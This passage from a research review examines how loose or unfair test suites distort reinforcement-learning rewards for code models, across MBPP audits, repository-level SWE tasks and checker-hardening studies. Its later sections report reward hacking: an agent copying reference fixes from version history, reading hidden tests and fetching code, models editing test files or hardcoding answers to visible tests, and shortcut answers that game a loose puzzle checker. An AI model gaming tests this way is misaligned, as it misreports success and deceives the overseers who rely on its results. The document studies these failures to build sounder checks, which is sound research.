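During training, about 58.8% of rollouts were rewarded in the MBPP runs and 50.4% in the MBPP+ runs, a gap of 8.37 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from programs that passed the original tests but would have failed the additional ones. These programs made up 8.82% of all rollouts in the MBPP runs, or about 15% of the rewarded ones. (One passage in the paper describes 8.82% as a share of rewarded rollouts, but the other counts are consistent only with a share of all rollouts.) The share of programs that would pass the extended suite was almost the same in both sets of runs.

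These programs are only apparent false positives, because MBPP+ can also be wrong. Zhang's first attempts to check them by sampling failed. In a blind review of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on faults in the test suites. A second review covered 20 programs that Zhang had classified as wrong, and evidence overturned six of those verdicts. Zhang then stopped sampling and audited all 2,821 apparent false positives from the main model.

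The audit used written rules for each problem, and Zhang personally approved every rule. A program counted as wrong only if none of four excuses applied:

- **The extended test is wrong.** One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution forgets earlier, longer runs, so for "Aaa" the test demands 0 instead of 1. Of the 102 additional tests for this problem, 48 reject correct programs.
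- **The input breaks the problem's own rules.** One exercise takes whole numbers, but three of its additional tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, on which a correct program may crash.
- **The test follows an arbitrary choice in the reference solution.** One exercise says to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference also removes names that have capitals after the first letter, although the problem statement never mentions this.
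- **The program is correct but runs out of time or memory.**

Zhang revised the rules several times, and each revision could only reduce the number of programs verified as wrong. Their share fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. The 95% interval for the final share is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from a few problems.

Counting the excused failures as wrong roughly doubles the number of wrong programs. Of the 2,821 programs, 2,694 still failed MBPP+ after Zhang allowed for slow execution, and a researcher who trusted the suite would have called all of them wrong. Counting the same way raises DeepSeek's total from 976 to 2,046 and Llama's from 1,366 to 2,082.

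On the average problem with apparent false positives, 80.8% of them were really wrong. The share across all problems combined is much lower because a handful of problems with faulty extended tests produced a large number of excusable failures. On most affected problems, then, the apparent false positives that the original tests rewarded were mainly buggy programs.

The audit is exploratory, and one person made the rulings, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would agree. A separate check gives the labels some support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, read programs from the two replication models without running them. Given a program with a verified bug and a correct program, it rated the correct one more likely to pass about 89% to 90% of the time. When Zhang gave the larger model its own programs to judge, it did so about 62% of the time, so this method may not work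 for a model's own mistakes.

### Predicting where the errors will occur

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and ran both suites on them. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs passing MBPP that fail MBPP+. Leakiness was 15.3% across all problems, but about two thirds of problems had no measured leakiness.

Leakiness predicted which problems would later reward apparent false positives. The rank correlation was 0.80 for the main model, where 1 means both measures rank the problems identically, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. Zhang had also preregistered a simpler comparison. Apparent false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 training problems with measurable leakiness, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

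Leakiness strongly predicts the later errors in the reward. A high correlation is expected, because both are measured with the same pair of suites and the model changed little during training. The correlation does not establish whether leakiness also predicts harm or a benefit from better tests.

An unsound suite can still score zero, because 16 samples can miss a rare bug. On hard problems, the untrained model sometimes wrote only one program that passed, so the score depended entirely on that program. Training later produced apparent false positives on 74 problems that the first audit had marked as clean, but these added little to the total.

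Repairs are practical because the 18 worst problems account for about half of all apparent false positives. However, some of them rank so high because their MBPP+ tests are faulty, so repairing them would mean correcting the extended suite as well as the original.

### Groups in which every accepted program is wrong

When correct and buggy programs in the same group both pass, GRPO reinforces them equally. The problem is worse when a group has no correct program, because any program that passes is buggy.

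Suppose eight rollouts attempt the exercise about removing the first and last occurrence of a character, and three delete every occurrence while five crash. Under the original tests, each buggy program gets an advantage of +1.29 and each crashing one gets −0.77, so the update reinforces only the buggy programs. A suite that includes a string with three occurrences of the character rejects all eight, so the group produces no update. The better tests stop the bug from being reinforced in this case, but they don't give the model a correct solution to learn from, which may help explain why switching suites improved accuracy so little.

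In Zhang's runs, among groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was an apparent false positive in 11.9% of groups for Qwen, 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama. These figures rely on MBPP+ verdicts, which are sometimes wrong, so some of the programs counted as false positives are actually correct.

The problem is much worse on the leakiest exercises, where every accepted program in the first audit had failed MBPP+. For the main model, about 77% of the groups on these exercises contained both accepted and rejected programs, and so produced updates. Only 14.9% of these mixed groups included a program that passed both suites, compared with 98.8% of mixed groups on exercises with no measured leakiness.

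### Selection or learning

Zhang found no sign that the model wrote more wrong programs, even though so many updates rewarded them. Zhang interprets this to mean that the short suite selects and rewards mistakes the model already makes, but that training does not teach the model to exploit the suite. The evidence is exploratory, apart from a preregistered follow-up with longer runs.

The share of apparent false positives among rewarded programs barely changed with training. It was 15.3% in the untrained model's samples, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. If the model were learning to exploit the tests, the share should have risen. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. The same problems produced the errors throughout, and the correlation with leakiness was 0.77 early in training and 0.76 late.

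The untrained models already make most of the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 problems that kept producing apparent false positives with a characteristic output, then drew new samples from the three untrained models. On nine of the 11, the untrained models' apparent false positives showed that output at least as often as the trained models' did. The count is seven or ten under other ways of combining the models. This comparison does not show that training left the frequency of the mistakes unchanged, a claim that depends on the flat shares.

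The model also did not settle on a single wrong program, as all 55 verified wrong programs for the problem with the most persistent errors were different. Zhang found no signs of deliberate cheating either. Measurements of the final DeepSeek and Llama models showed no clear tendency for training to raise the probability of false positives more than that of correct programs of similar length.

Because 400 steps may be too few for the habit to form, Zhang preregistered new runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek and Llama, using three seeds per suite. The main outcome was the share of groups in which every accepted program was an apparent false positive.

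| Model | Change per 100 steps, in points | 90% interval | Smallest rise the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −0.01 | −0.33 to +0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | −0.77 to +0.75 | 1.0 |

Neither model shows growth, although both continued to write more correct programs. The test is well powered only for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's interval still allows a rise of up to about 2.5 points over 800 steps. For Llama, the test would miss a rise of about four points over the full run nearly two times in three. The follow-up did not include Qwen, the main model.

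Another limit is that the models rarely returned to each problem. The totals in the paper imply 16 rollouts per step, or two groups of eight, so a 400-step run visits each of the 250 problems only about three times, and an 800-step run about six. Persistent errors therefore had far fewer chances to spread than in Plesner and colleagues' runs, which visited each problem about 33 times. The follow-up also reused the same 250 problems, so it does not show whether the results hold for other kinds of exercise.

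The results therefore support selection over learning for short runs, but they don't show what happens in long ones. In the theoretical case where an accepted bug competes with a correct program, the bug's share changes gradually, and three visits could be too few to show whether it is rising or falling. Zhang compares the results with Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts that wrong programs eventually disappear when J is positive. Only DeepSeek's slight decline matches that prediction, and Zhang leaves the flat shares in the other two models as an open question.

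### Possible harm on some problems

A small average loss could hide a larger loss on some problems, so after seeing the data, Zhang split the 128 held-out MBPP problems by leakiness. The models never trained on these problems, but they might have learned a general habit, such as ignoring an edge case, that similar tests in training did not penalize.

The Qwen results fit that idea. On the 47 problems with measurable leakiness, the MBPP+ runs finished 1.60 points ahead (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82) and led in all five seeds. On the other 81 problems, there was almost no difference.

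Three checks weaken this result. Five problems account for 60% of the total difference, and without them the interval includes zero. Zhang also tried 106 reasonable ways of dividing the problems. After correcting for this, the probability of such a strong result by chance ranges from 9% to 39%, depending on the method. Most importantly, the harm did not replicate. On DeepSeek's leaky problems, the MBPP runs did better by 1.39 points. Llama's result favored MBPP+ but was too uncertain to interpret.

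The table compares this with the findings that recurred in all three models.

| Finding | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and later apparent false positives | Preregistered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of apparent false positives on leaky training problems, in points | Preregistered | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Apparent false positives verified as wrong | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
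| Lead of MBPP+ runs on leaky held-out problems, in points | Exploratory | +1.60 | −1.39 | Positive, unclear |

Llama's 62.8% does not show that the short suite harmed it most, because Zhang audited Llama's programs less thoroughly and 9.3% of its failures were not valid Python. DeepSeek's verified share was well above the 10% minimum that Zhang had preregistered, but the exact percentages are exploratory.

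The findings about which programs earned reward all replicated, but the one about an effect on ability did not. A weak suite made the training reward misleading in every model. Any damage to the models' ability was too small or too inconsistent for this design to measure.

All three models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and MBPP exercises usually take only a few lines of code. Larger models might make fewer of these simple mistakes, or they might be better at finding gaps in the tests. Longer tasks give a program more ways to pass the tests without solving the task, and Zhang cites evidence that reward exploitation increases with task length. A stronger test of the selection account would use longer tasks and repeat each one dozens of times during training, with the same two suites and enough seeds to detect a half-point gap.

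## Stronger and fairer tests in repository-level training

Open-source projects, which keep their code in repositories, supply longer tasks than MBPP. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and developers submit fixes as pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that usually include new tests. Two teams turned such fixes into training tasks and compared the original tests with better ones. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on improving tests that reject correct fixes, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, put more work into improving tests that accept wrong ones. Each team reports gains on held-out tasks from correcting the error it concentrated on. But Zhang and colleagues found no detectable benefit from also adding tests to catch wrong fixes.

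### From pull request to reward

To make a training task, dataset builders restore the repository to its state before the fix. They split the pull request into the code change, which becomes the reference fix, and the tests, which they hide from the model. The model works as an agent, reading the issue and then searching files, running commands and editing code over as many as 80 or 100 turns. The training software then runs two kinds of hidden test on the finished set of edits, called a patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must now pass, while pass-to-pass tests check that the patch has not broken anything else. The reward follows the all-tests-pass rule.

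Most collections include a task if its tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. This shows that the reward is attainable, but not which other patches would pass. The developer wrote the tests already knowing the fix, mainly to stop the bug from returning, and they often require behavior that the issue doesn't mention.

Liu and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. In a task from Pillow, an image library, the reported issue is that inverting a black-and-white image raises an error. The reward depends on a single test, which calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns full reward. In a task from Azure's Linux agent, the reported issue is that the help text omits an option. A patch that adds the option to the printed text earns no reward, because the test passes only if the function `usage()` returns the text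 instead of printing it.

### Correct fixes that earn nothing

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks, for false negatives, which are cases where tests reject a correct fix. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. A task counted as having a false negative only if its tests rejected an alternative that the model judged to be a reasonable reading of the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) met this standard.

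These errors were most common on tasks that looked hardest. The team drew a training set of 512 original tasks and sampled eight attempts at each from Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained. The model never solved 77 of the tasks, and 74% of those had tests that reject correct fixes. Among the 435 tasks it solved between one and seven times, 20% had such tests. Both figures exclude tasks that the team repaired by clarifying the issue. Including them raises the shares to 83% and 28%.

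Human labels from an earlier project show a similar contrast (61% against 21%). Two authors also reviewed 45 of the suspect assertions without seeing the audit's verdicts. Both agreed that the issue and repository left the required detail open for all eight assertions from never-solved tasks, but for only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. The 20% figure may therefore be somewhat too high.

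The repairs provide a more direct check. When the team added the missing requirement to an issue, the model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. The average did not change on unmodified tasks that the team remeasured. One task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, required an exact error message that the issue did not give. Adding the message to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

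### Which errors carry gradient

Only groups with mixed rewards contribute to the update, so a test that rejects every correct fix affects training less than one that rejects only some. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference over three runs on the original tasks. The runs produced 3,840 groups, of which 2,365 contributed to the update.

| Tasks in the original training set | Share of tasks | Share of groups with gradient |
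|---|---|---|
| Never solved, tests reject correct fixes | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved, tests reject correct fixes | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| All other tasks | 72.3% | 79.6% |

The sometimes-solved tasks with unfair tests therefore supplied about a fifth of the training signal. To see which patches training had rewarded in those groups, the team disabled the faulty assertions on 20 of these tasks and ran the remaining tests again. Thirty percent of the patches that had earned no reward now passed. At least one such patch appeared in 26 of the 49 groups with gradient. In these groups, GRPO had been discouraging patches whose only detected fault concerned a detail that the issue never specified.

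The few updates from never-solved tasks can also reinforce the wrong behavior. In another moto task, the issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but a hidden test checks that a second function does so too. In the two runs with detailed records, 30 of 40 attempts fulfilled the request but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt also changed the second function, so the update reinforced doing more than the user had requested.

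A common way to clean training data is to drop every task that the model never solves. This would remove 40% of the tasks with unfair tests, but only 4% of the groups in which those tests influence the model.

### Training on fairer tests

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds each. Two are the matched original and audited sets described earlier. The filtered set is the original with its 77 never-solved tasks replaced by sometimes-solved ones. The hardened set is the audited set with extra tests that catch wrong patches. Each run lasted 80 steps, or two and a half passes through the set, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task.

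They evaluated the models on tasks from two benchmarks of real issues: SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had screened, and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a single attempt and the average gain over the untrained model.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
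| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Auditing added 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Averaged over the two benchmarks, each of the three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the sets were equally good. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the audited runs' average lead is roughly 0.2 to 5.0 points. The evidence that auditing helps is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

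The filtered set showed no such gain, but this result depends heavily on one run that scored 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4. The filtered runs had the highest share of groups with a gradient, 70.8% against 65.9% for the audited runs, so more training signal cannot explain the audited set's lead.

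The benefit of auditing appeared late. The team tested every run at regular intervals on 100 separate tasks, and scores stayed close through step 40. By step 80, the original runs' average had fallen to 48.0%, from 52.5% at step 30, while the audited runs finished at 53.0%. The main comparison leaves out most of this decline because it uses each run's best checkpoint on these 100 tasks, which came at steps 20 to 30 for the original set. The timing fits the theoretical result that false negatives do most harm late in training, but that theory predicts slower progress rather than a decline, which persistent errors that reward arbitrary details could produce.

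The gain has at least two possible causes. Fewer updates came from tests that reject correct fixes, and the model could learn from the never-solved tasks that remained. Those tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups that produced a gradient, compared with 2.6% in the original set. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of removing and replacing bad tasks.

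In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team used a language model to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them, then trained one of its own models on the rest. The model's scores improved on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, but were about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Here too, the filter changed the mix of tasks as well as the accuracy of the rewards.

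### When a generated test has a veto

A third experiment changed the test for each training task without changing the model or the training method. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a test from the issue and a second agent repairs the code. The repair agent sees the test's output and revises the patch up to five times, while the test stays fixed. Both agents use Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B.

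They trained two versions of the repair agent for 100 steps each, one with a test written by a language model and the other with one of the official fail-to-pass tests, which they call an oracle test. They then evaluated both agents on SWE-bench Verified with the same generated tests.

| Tests in training | Solved before revision | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 67.6% | 70.9% |
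| Oracle | 68.3% | 72.6% |

Oracle tests did better than generated tests by 0.7 points before revision and by 1.7 after it. The reward rules suggest that the difference comes mainly from false negatives, where a generated test rejects a correct patch. In both versions, a patch earned full reward (1.5 for a first attempt, 1.0 after revision) only if it passed both the selected test and the complete official suite. A wrong patch that passed a lenient generated test could therefore earn only 0.2. A patch that passed the official suite but failed the generated test earned just 0.1, the same as a patch that failed both.

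Such vetoes were probably common. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained test-writing agent produced a test that failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix for 22.2% of tasks. Training raised this to 62.2%. A bad test also misleads an agent guided by the test's output. The untrained repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks with no test, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test-writing agent, and 69.4% with oracle tests.

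The training comparison combines two effects, because the test both determines the reward and provides the feedback the agent learns to use when revising its code. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs, so they do not show how much the results of a second training run would differ. The 1.7-point gap is modest evidence that unfair tests reduce accuracy.

### Wrong patches that earn full reward

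Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in a larger pool. They began with 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, Scale-SWE and SWE-rebench V2, and kept the 17,861 whose tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix. For these tasks, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches, such as shortcuts that handled only the reported case, and correct patches that differed from the reference fix. It then ran the tests on both.

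A plausible wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 tasks (30.0%), and the tests rejected correct patches on another 3,143 (17.6%). The 30.0% is the share of tasks with a known gap, not the share of wrong patches that pass, and it does not measure how often a model would write such a patch. A suite may still be unsound even if no such patch was found. The verdicts also rely on the agent's own judgement of which patches were wrong.

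Earlier quality filters had left many of these errors in place. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to remove unsound tasks, but 21.8% of its audited tasks still had loose tests and 23.1% had over-restrictive ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining loose tests to the use of filters that only read the issue, the tests and the reference fix. Such filters can detect when a test requires something the issue does not ask for, but they cannot show whether a wrong patch would pass.

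Liu and colleagues first compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit, including 1,233 whose issues they had clarified, with training on 7,500 controls from the same three collections. Training on the tasks that passed gave higher scores on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints compared. But more than 90% of the controls had failed the audit, compared with 58% of the whole pool, so the comparison overstates the benefit of auditing an ordinary dataset. It also cannot show which fault mattered most, because the controls mixed loose tests, unfair tests and faulty reference fixes.

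### Strengthening the tests on identical tasks

The second comparison isolates the effect of the tests much better. The model that ran the audit also tried to strengthen the 5,351 loose suites, using the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests. It first assessed whether a partial fix or shortcut could earn full reward. If so, it tightened existing checks or added new ones.

Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The instructions ruled out checks tied to private functions, internal constants or the exact wording of the reference fix, because such checks could replace false positives with false negatives. The software kept a strengthened suite if the suite still rejected the original code and accepted the reference fix.

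This produced 4,909 strengthened suites, averaging about four new tests each. About 15% gained no new graded test, but most of these contained a stricter version of an existing test. One original suite contained the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`. Python treats the second argument as an error message, so the line checked only that the list was not empty. The replacement compares the list with its exact expected contents.

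The acceptance rule was weak because every original suite already met it. A new suite could meet it and still accept the wrong patch that exposed the old one, or reject correct patches other than the reference fix. Liu and colleagues later added a step that runs a shortcut patch against both suites, but they applied it to only 20 tasks, after producing the suites used in training. One of those tasks is to add support for whole directories to doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code blocks in documentation. A patch that looked only for files ending in .md or .rst, ignoring the user's settings, passed the original tests but failed the strengthened ones.

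After discarding 20 unusable suites, the team trained Qwen3.5-4B once on the remaining 4,889 tasks with their original tests and once with the strengthened ones. The run with strengthened tests scored higher at every checkpoint compared. At step 200 it solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, while the run with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. The untrained model solves 47.4% under slightly different sampling settings, so training added about 8 points with the original tests and nearly 12 with the strengthened ones.

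A difference of 3.6 points is similar to the effect of some routine training choices. In separate runs, averaging the loss within each attempt instead of over all tokens in the batch lowered the mean score by 3.4 points. A model can also learn a great deal when some tests are loose. The same 4B model reached 62.0% after training on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with unmodified tests, although the audit found loose tests on about 28% of the R2E-Gym tasks examined.

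The paper's conclusion attributes part of the 4B model's best score, 65.0%, to strengthened tests, but according to its appendix, that run did not use them. A final run with Qwen3.5-9B did use them and scored 65.7%, compared with 63.8% for an earlier run. However, the final run also used two other new training settings, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the tests.

### Slower mastery

Liu and colleagues permanently retire a task from training once all eight attempts in a group pass. By step 250, they had retired 40.9% of tasks in the run with the original tests and 29.0% in the run with strengthened tests, a difference of about 580 tasks. They interpret this gap as an estimate of how much of the apparent mastery under the original tests was false.

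That estimate is rough because the two models had already learned from different rewards, and the strengthened tests may reject some correct patches. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not regrade the same patches with both suites.

The retirement rule may also explain part of the benefit. If a loose suite accepts eight flawed patches, the rule retires a task the model has not learned to solve. A stronger suite keeps the task in use, so the model can keep learning from it. The strengthened run could benefit from a larger supply of useful tasks as well as from more accurate rewards. In a run with the same rule on other data, the 4B model also got worse at retired tasks that it had supposedly mastered. Its mean reward on them fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500.

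### Copying the reference fix

Stronger tests cannot stop an agent from copying the reference fix, because a copied fix is correct. Liu and colleagues measured this form of cheating by running Qwen3.8-27B on 60 trials from SWE-bench Pro, with and without access to the internet and the repository's later version history.

| | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Trials solved | 39 | 30 |
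| Trials with cheating | 19 | 0 |

In the open environment, the agent found the reference fix in the version history in 17 trials, read the hidden tests in 13 and fetched source code over the network in seven. Some trials involved more than one of these methods. Cheating raised the share of trials solved from 50.0% to 65.0%. Sealing the environment removed 19 cheated solutions but lowered the total number of solutions by only nine, so the agent could probably have solved about half of the cheated trials without cheating.

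Training can lead a model to use such access routinely. In one run with the later history left in place, the 9B model looked at it in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and 99% by step 200. Liu and colleagues removed the later history and blocked outside network access in their main training and evaluation runs.

### Hardening the audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues found that wrong patches were also common among those that passed their fairer tests. The untrained model produced 1,854 distinct passing patches on the audited tasks, and 26.1% of them were false positives. This count is conservative because both judging models had to call a patch wrong, and a script had to show that it broke behaviour that the original code and the reference fix both got right. Another 37.3% remained undetermined.

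The team turned these scripts into new tests. They kept a test only if it accepted the original code, the reference fix and every passing patch that they had not classified as a false positive. The last condition protects correct alternative solutions from being rejected, a check that Liu and colleagues' procedure lacked. This produced 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks.

In a fresh sample of passing patches from training, the new tests caught 25.3% of the false positives. Another 51.7% were on tasks with no new tests, so the tests caught about half of the false positives on the tasks they covered. The team added no tests to 81 tasks with known false positives, mostly because the reference fix was the only correct passing patch, which left no independent correct patch to validate a new test. Those tasks may be the most damaging, since many of their groups probably contain no correct patch.

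Training with the extra tests barely changed how often the model made the mistakes they targeted. In the two seeds the team could compare, the model trained with these tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them. Stricter grading therefore accounts for nearly all of the 13-point drop in training reward on the hardened tasks. Held-out scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between seeds. Zhang found a similar pattern on short exercises.

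These benchmarks could also miss a real improvement. Their ordinary tests accept some wrong patches, so a model that wrote more careful patches might not score any higher.

### Why the hardening results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Tasks with strengthened tests | 4,889 of 4,889 | 143 of 512 |
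| What the new tests check | Mostly the requested change | Only existing behaviour |
| False positives caught | Not measured | 25% |
| Length of training | At least 350 steps | 80 steps |
| Runs per suite | 1 | 3 |
| Change on SWE-bench Verified | At least +3.6 points at step 200 | −0.1 points |

The results could differ simply because the two studies strengthened different shares of their tasks. Liu and colleagues selected only tasks with loose tests and strengthened all of them, while Zhang and colleagues added tests to 28% of an ordinary mixture. If the benefit is proportional to that share, a gain of 3.6 points from strengthening every task would shrink to about one point at 28%. On SWE-bench Verified, the differences within Zhang and colleagues' three matched pairs of runs were −0.8, −0.3 and +1.0 points. These give a 95% interval of about 2.3 points on either side of zero, which excludes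 a gain of 3.6 points but easily includes a gain of one.

The two sets of new tests also catch different mistakes. All the tests that Zhang and colleagues added pass on the original code, so they can detect damage to existing features but not an incomplete fix. Nearly four fifths of the tests that Liu and colleagues added fail on the original code, so they check some part of the requested change. A model that learns to satisfy more of the issue should solve more benchmark tasks, since the benchmark's fail-to-pass tests also check the requested change. Avoiding rare damage elsewhere in the repository may be just as valuable to a user but affect the score less.

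Training length probably matters too. If Liu and colleagues used the same batches as in their main runs, their model had learned from about 25,600 attempts by step 200, compared with 10,240 in a whole run by Zhang and colleagues. But 200 such batches contain only 3,200 groups for 4,889 tasks, so the model had little chance to learn a particular bug on a particular task. The gain, if real, more likely reflects a general habit, such as handling every case that the issue mentions. The effect of model size is harder to assess, because neither team repeated its hardening experiment with a second model size under the same settings. The 4B model does start with lower accuracy, and theory predicts that false positives do more harm when accuracy is low.

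The larger result could also be partly chance, since it comes from one run per suite. Zhang and colleagues' three runs on the original tasks scored 58.1%, 60.1% and 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Those runs used identical tasks and tests, yet their 4.2-point spread is wider than the 3.6-point gap. The strengthened run led at every checkpoint, but this is only limited evidence against chance, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

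## Loose checkers and deliberate cheating

The tests that researchers added to MBPP and to repository tasks mainly catch failed attempts at a solution. A loose checker can also reward code that doesn't attempt the task, and training may then teach a model to look for ways to pass without solving it. More test cases can expose a program that handles only the expected inputs, but they can't stop one that tampers with the software running the tests.

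### Telling an exploit from a mistake

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both loose checking and deliberate cheating from a model trained for the paper. For a problem from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, the model wrote a program that sorts a list and limits how much each number can exceed the one before it. This method is right, but the problem also requires setting the first number to 1, which the program never does. Every list in the visible tests already contained a 1, so the program passed. On a HumanEval exercise, the same model wrote a program that recognised the two lists in the visible tests and returned a stored answer for each.

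Both programs pass the visible tests and would fail others, so test results alone cannot distinguish the bug from the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues therefore used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to read each program and classify it as one or the other. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other researchers define cheating by its results, but their definitions differ, so their rates measure different things. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, count a program as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on an incomplete set of tests and less than 0.1 on the complete set. Few accidental bugs would produce such a large gap, so the rule is a reasonable substitute for judging intent. Moya and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any stretch of training in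 which acceptance rises while correctness falls, which would include the spread of an accidental bug. Rajan calls a patch an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix.

### Hardening a checker before training

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for loopholes in checkers before any training. Ray wrote deliberately buggy checkers for arithmetic answers, structured commands to software tools, and short Python functions, and paired each with a strict checker. A program then generated the kinds of wrong answers that such bugs let through.

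The buggy code checker accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, and the strict one accepted none. In a separate comparison that tightened the checker step by step, the buggy version accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring a function to return its answer, instead of just printing the expected text, cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. About half of the false acceptances therefore came from how the checker read the output, and the rest from which inputs it tested.

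Ray also ran simple learning algorithms that chose from a fixed pool of answer templates and favoured those that earned reward. On arithmetic, one algorithm reached an average reward of 0.97 under the buggy checker, but only 17% of its answers were correct. Under the strict checker, its average reward was 0.91 and 91% of its answers were correct. These two figures had to match because the strict checker was also used to measure correctness.

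These learning runs covered arithmetic and tool commands, not code, and involved no language model. The pool already contained the exploits, so the algorithms only had to select them. The experiment shows that a loose reward favours an exploit once it is available, but it doesn't show how soon a language model would invent one.

### Two runs that differ only in the checker

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a loose checker and with a strict one, keeping everything else the same. The tasks were logic puzzles rather than programming problems. Each puzzle describes several trains, some heading east and some west, and the model must give a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

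The loose checker tests whether the answer assigns every listed train the right direction, so an answer that names the eastbound trains passes even though it contains no rule. The strict checker renames all the trains and cars and tests the answer again, so a list of the old names fails but a rule about red cars still works.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with a loose checker and the other with a strict checker. In the loose-checker run, scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250, after which the loose score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the strict-checker run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

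This is good evidence that a strict checker can prevent a model from learning a shortcut, although it comes from one run per checker. The strict checker was built to catch this particular shortcut, so we can infer little from the result about shortcuts that nobody has anticipated. If the researchers had stopped at step 200, they would have found no difference between the checkers.

The team also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles each. Of the 498 shortcuts the models took, 458 were on puzzles in the harder half of the difficulty levels. Olmo 3 32B took none, while Olmo 3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, took 13. This suggests that shortcuts emerge when honest solutions are hard to find and training continues for long enough, but comparing finished models cannot isolate either cause.

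### Loose checkers that models mostly left alone

A loose checker does not always produce cheating. Khalifa and colleagues built a small coding environment around the numbers game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and may edit both. It gets the training reward if the edited test passes. An exact check, hidden from the model, compares the answer with the original problem to determine whether it is right.

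They first trained eight models with GRPO on this loose reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the game. They then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The loose check had approved all of these answers, including the roughly 1.2% that cheated. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two eventually cheated on more than 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

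When the team removed the cheating examples from the worked answers used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero for the whole run. The model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any condition. The checker was equally loose in both runs, so the difference came from what the model had learned beforehand.

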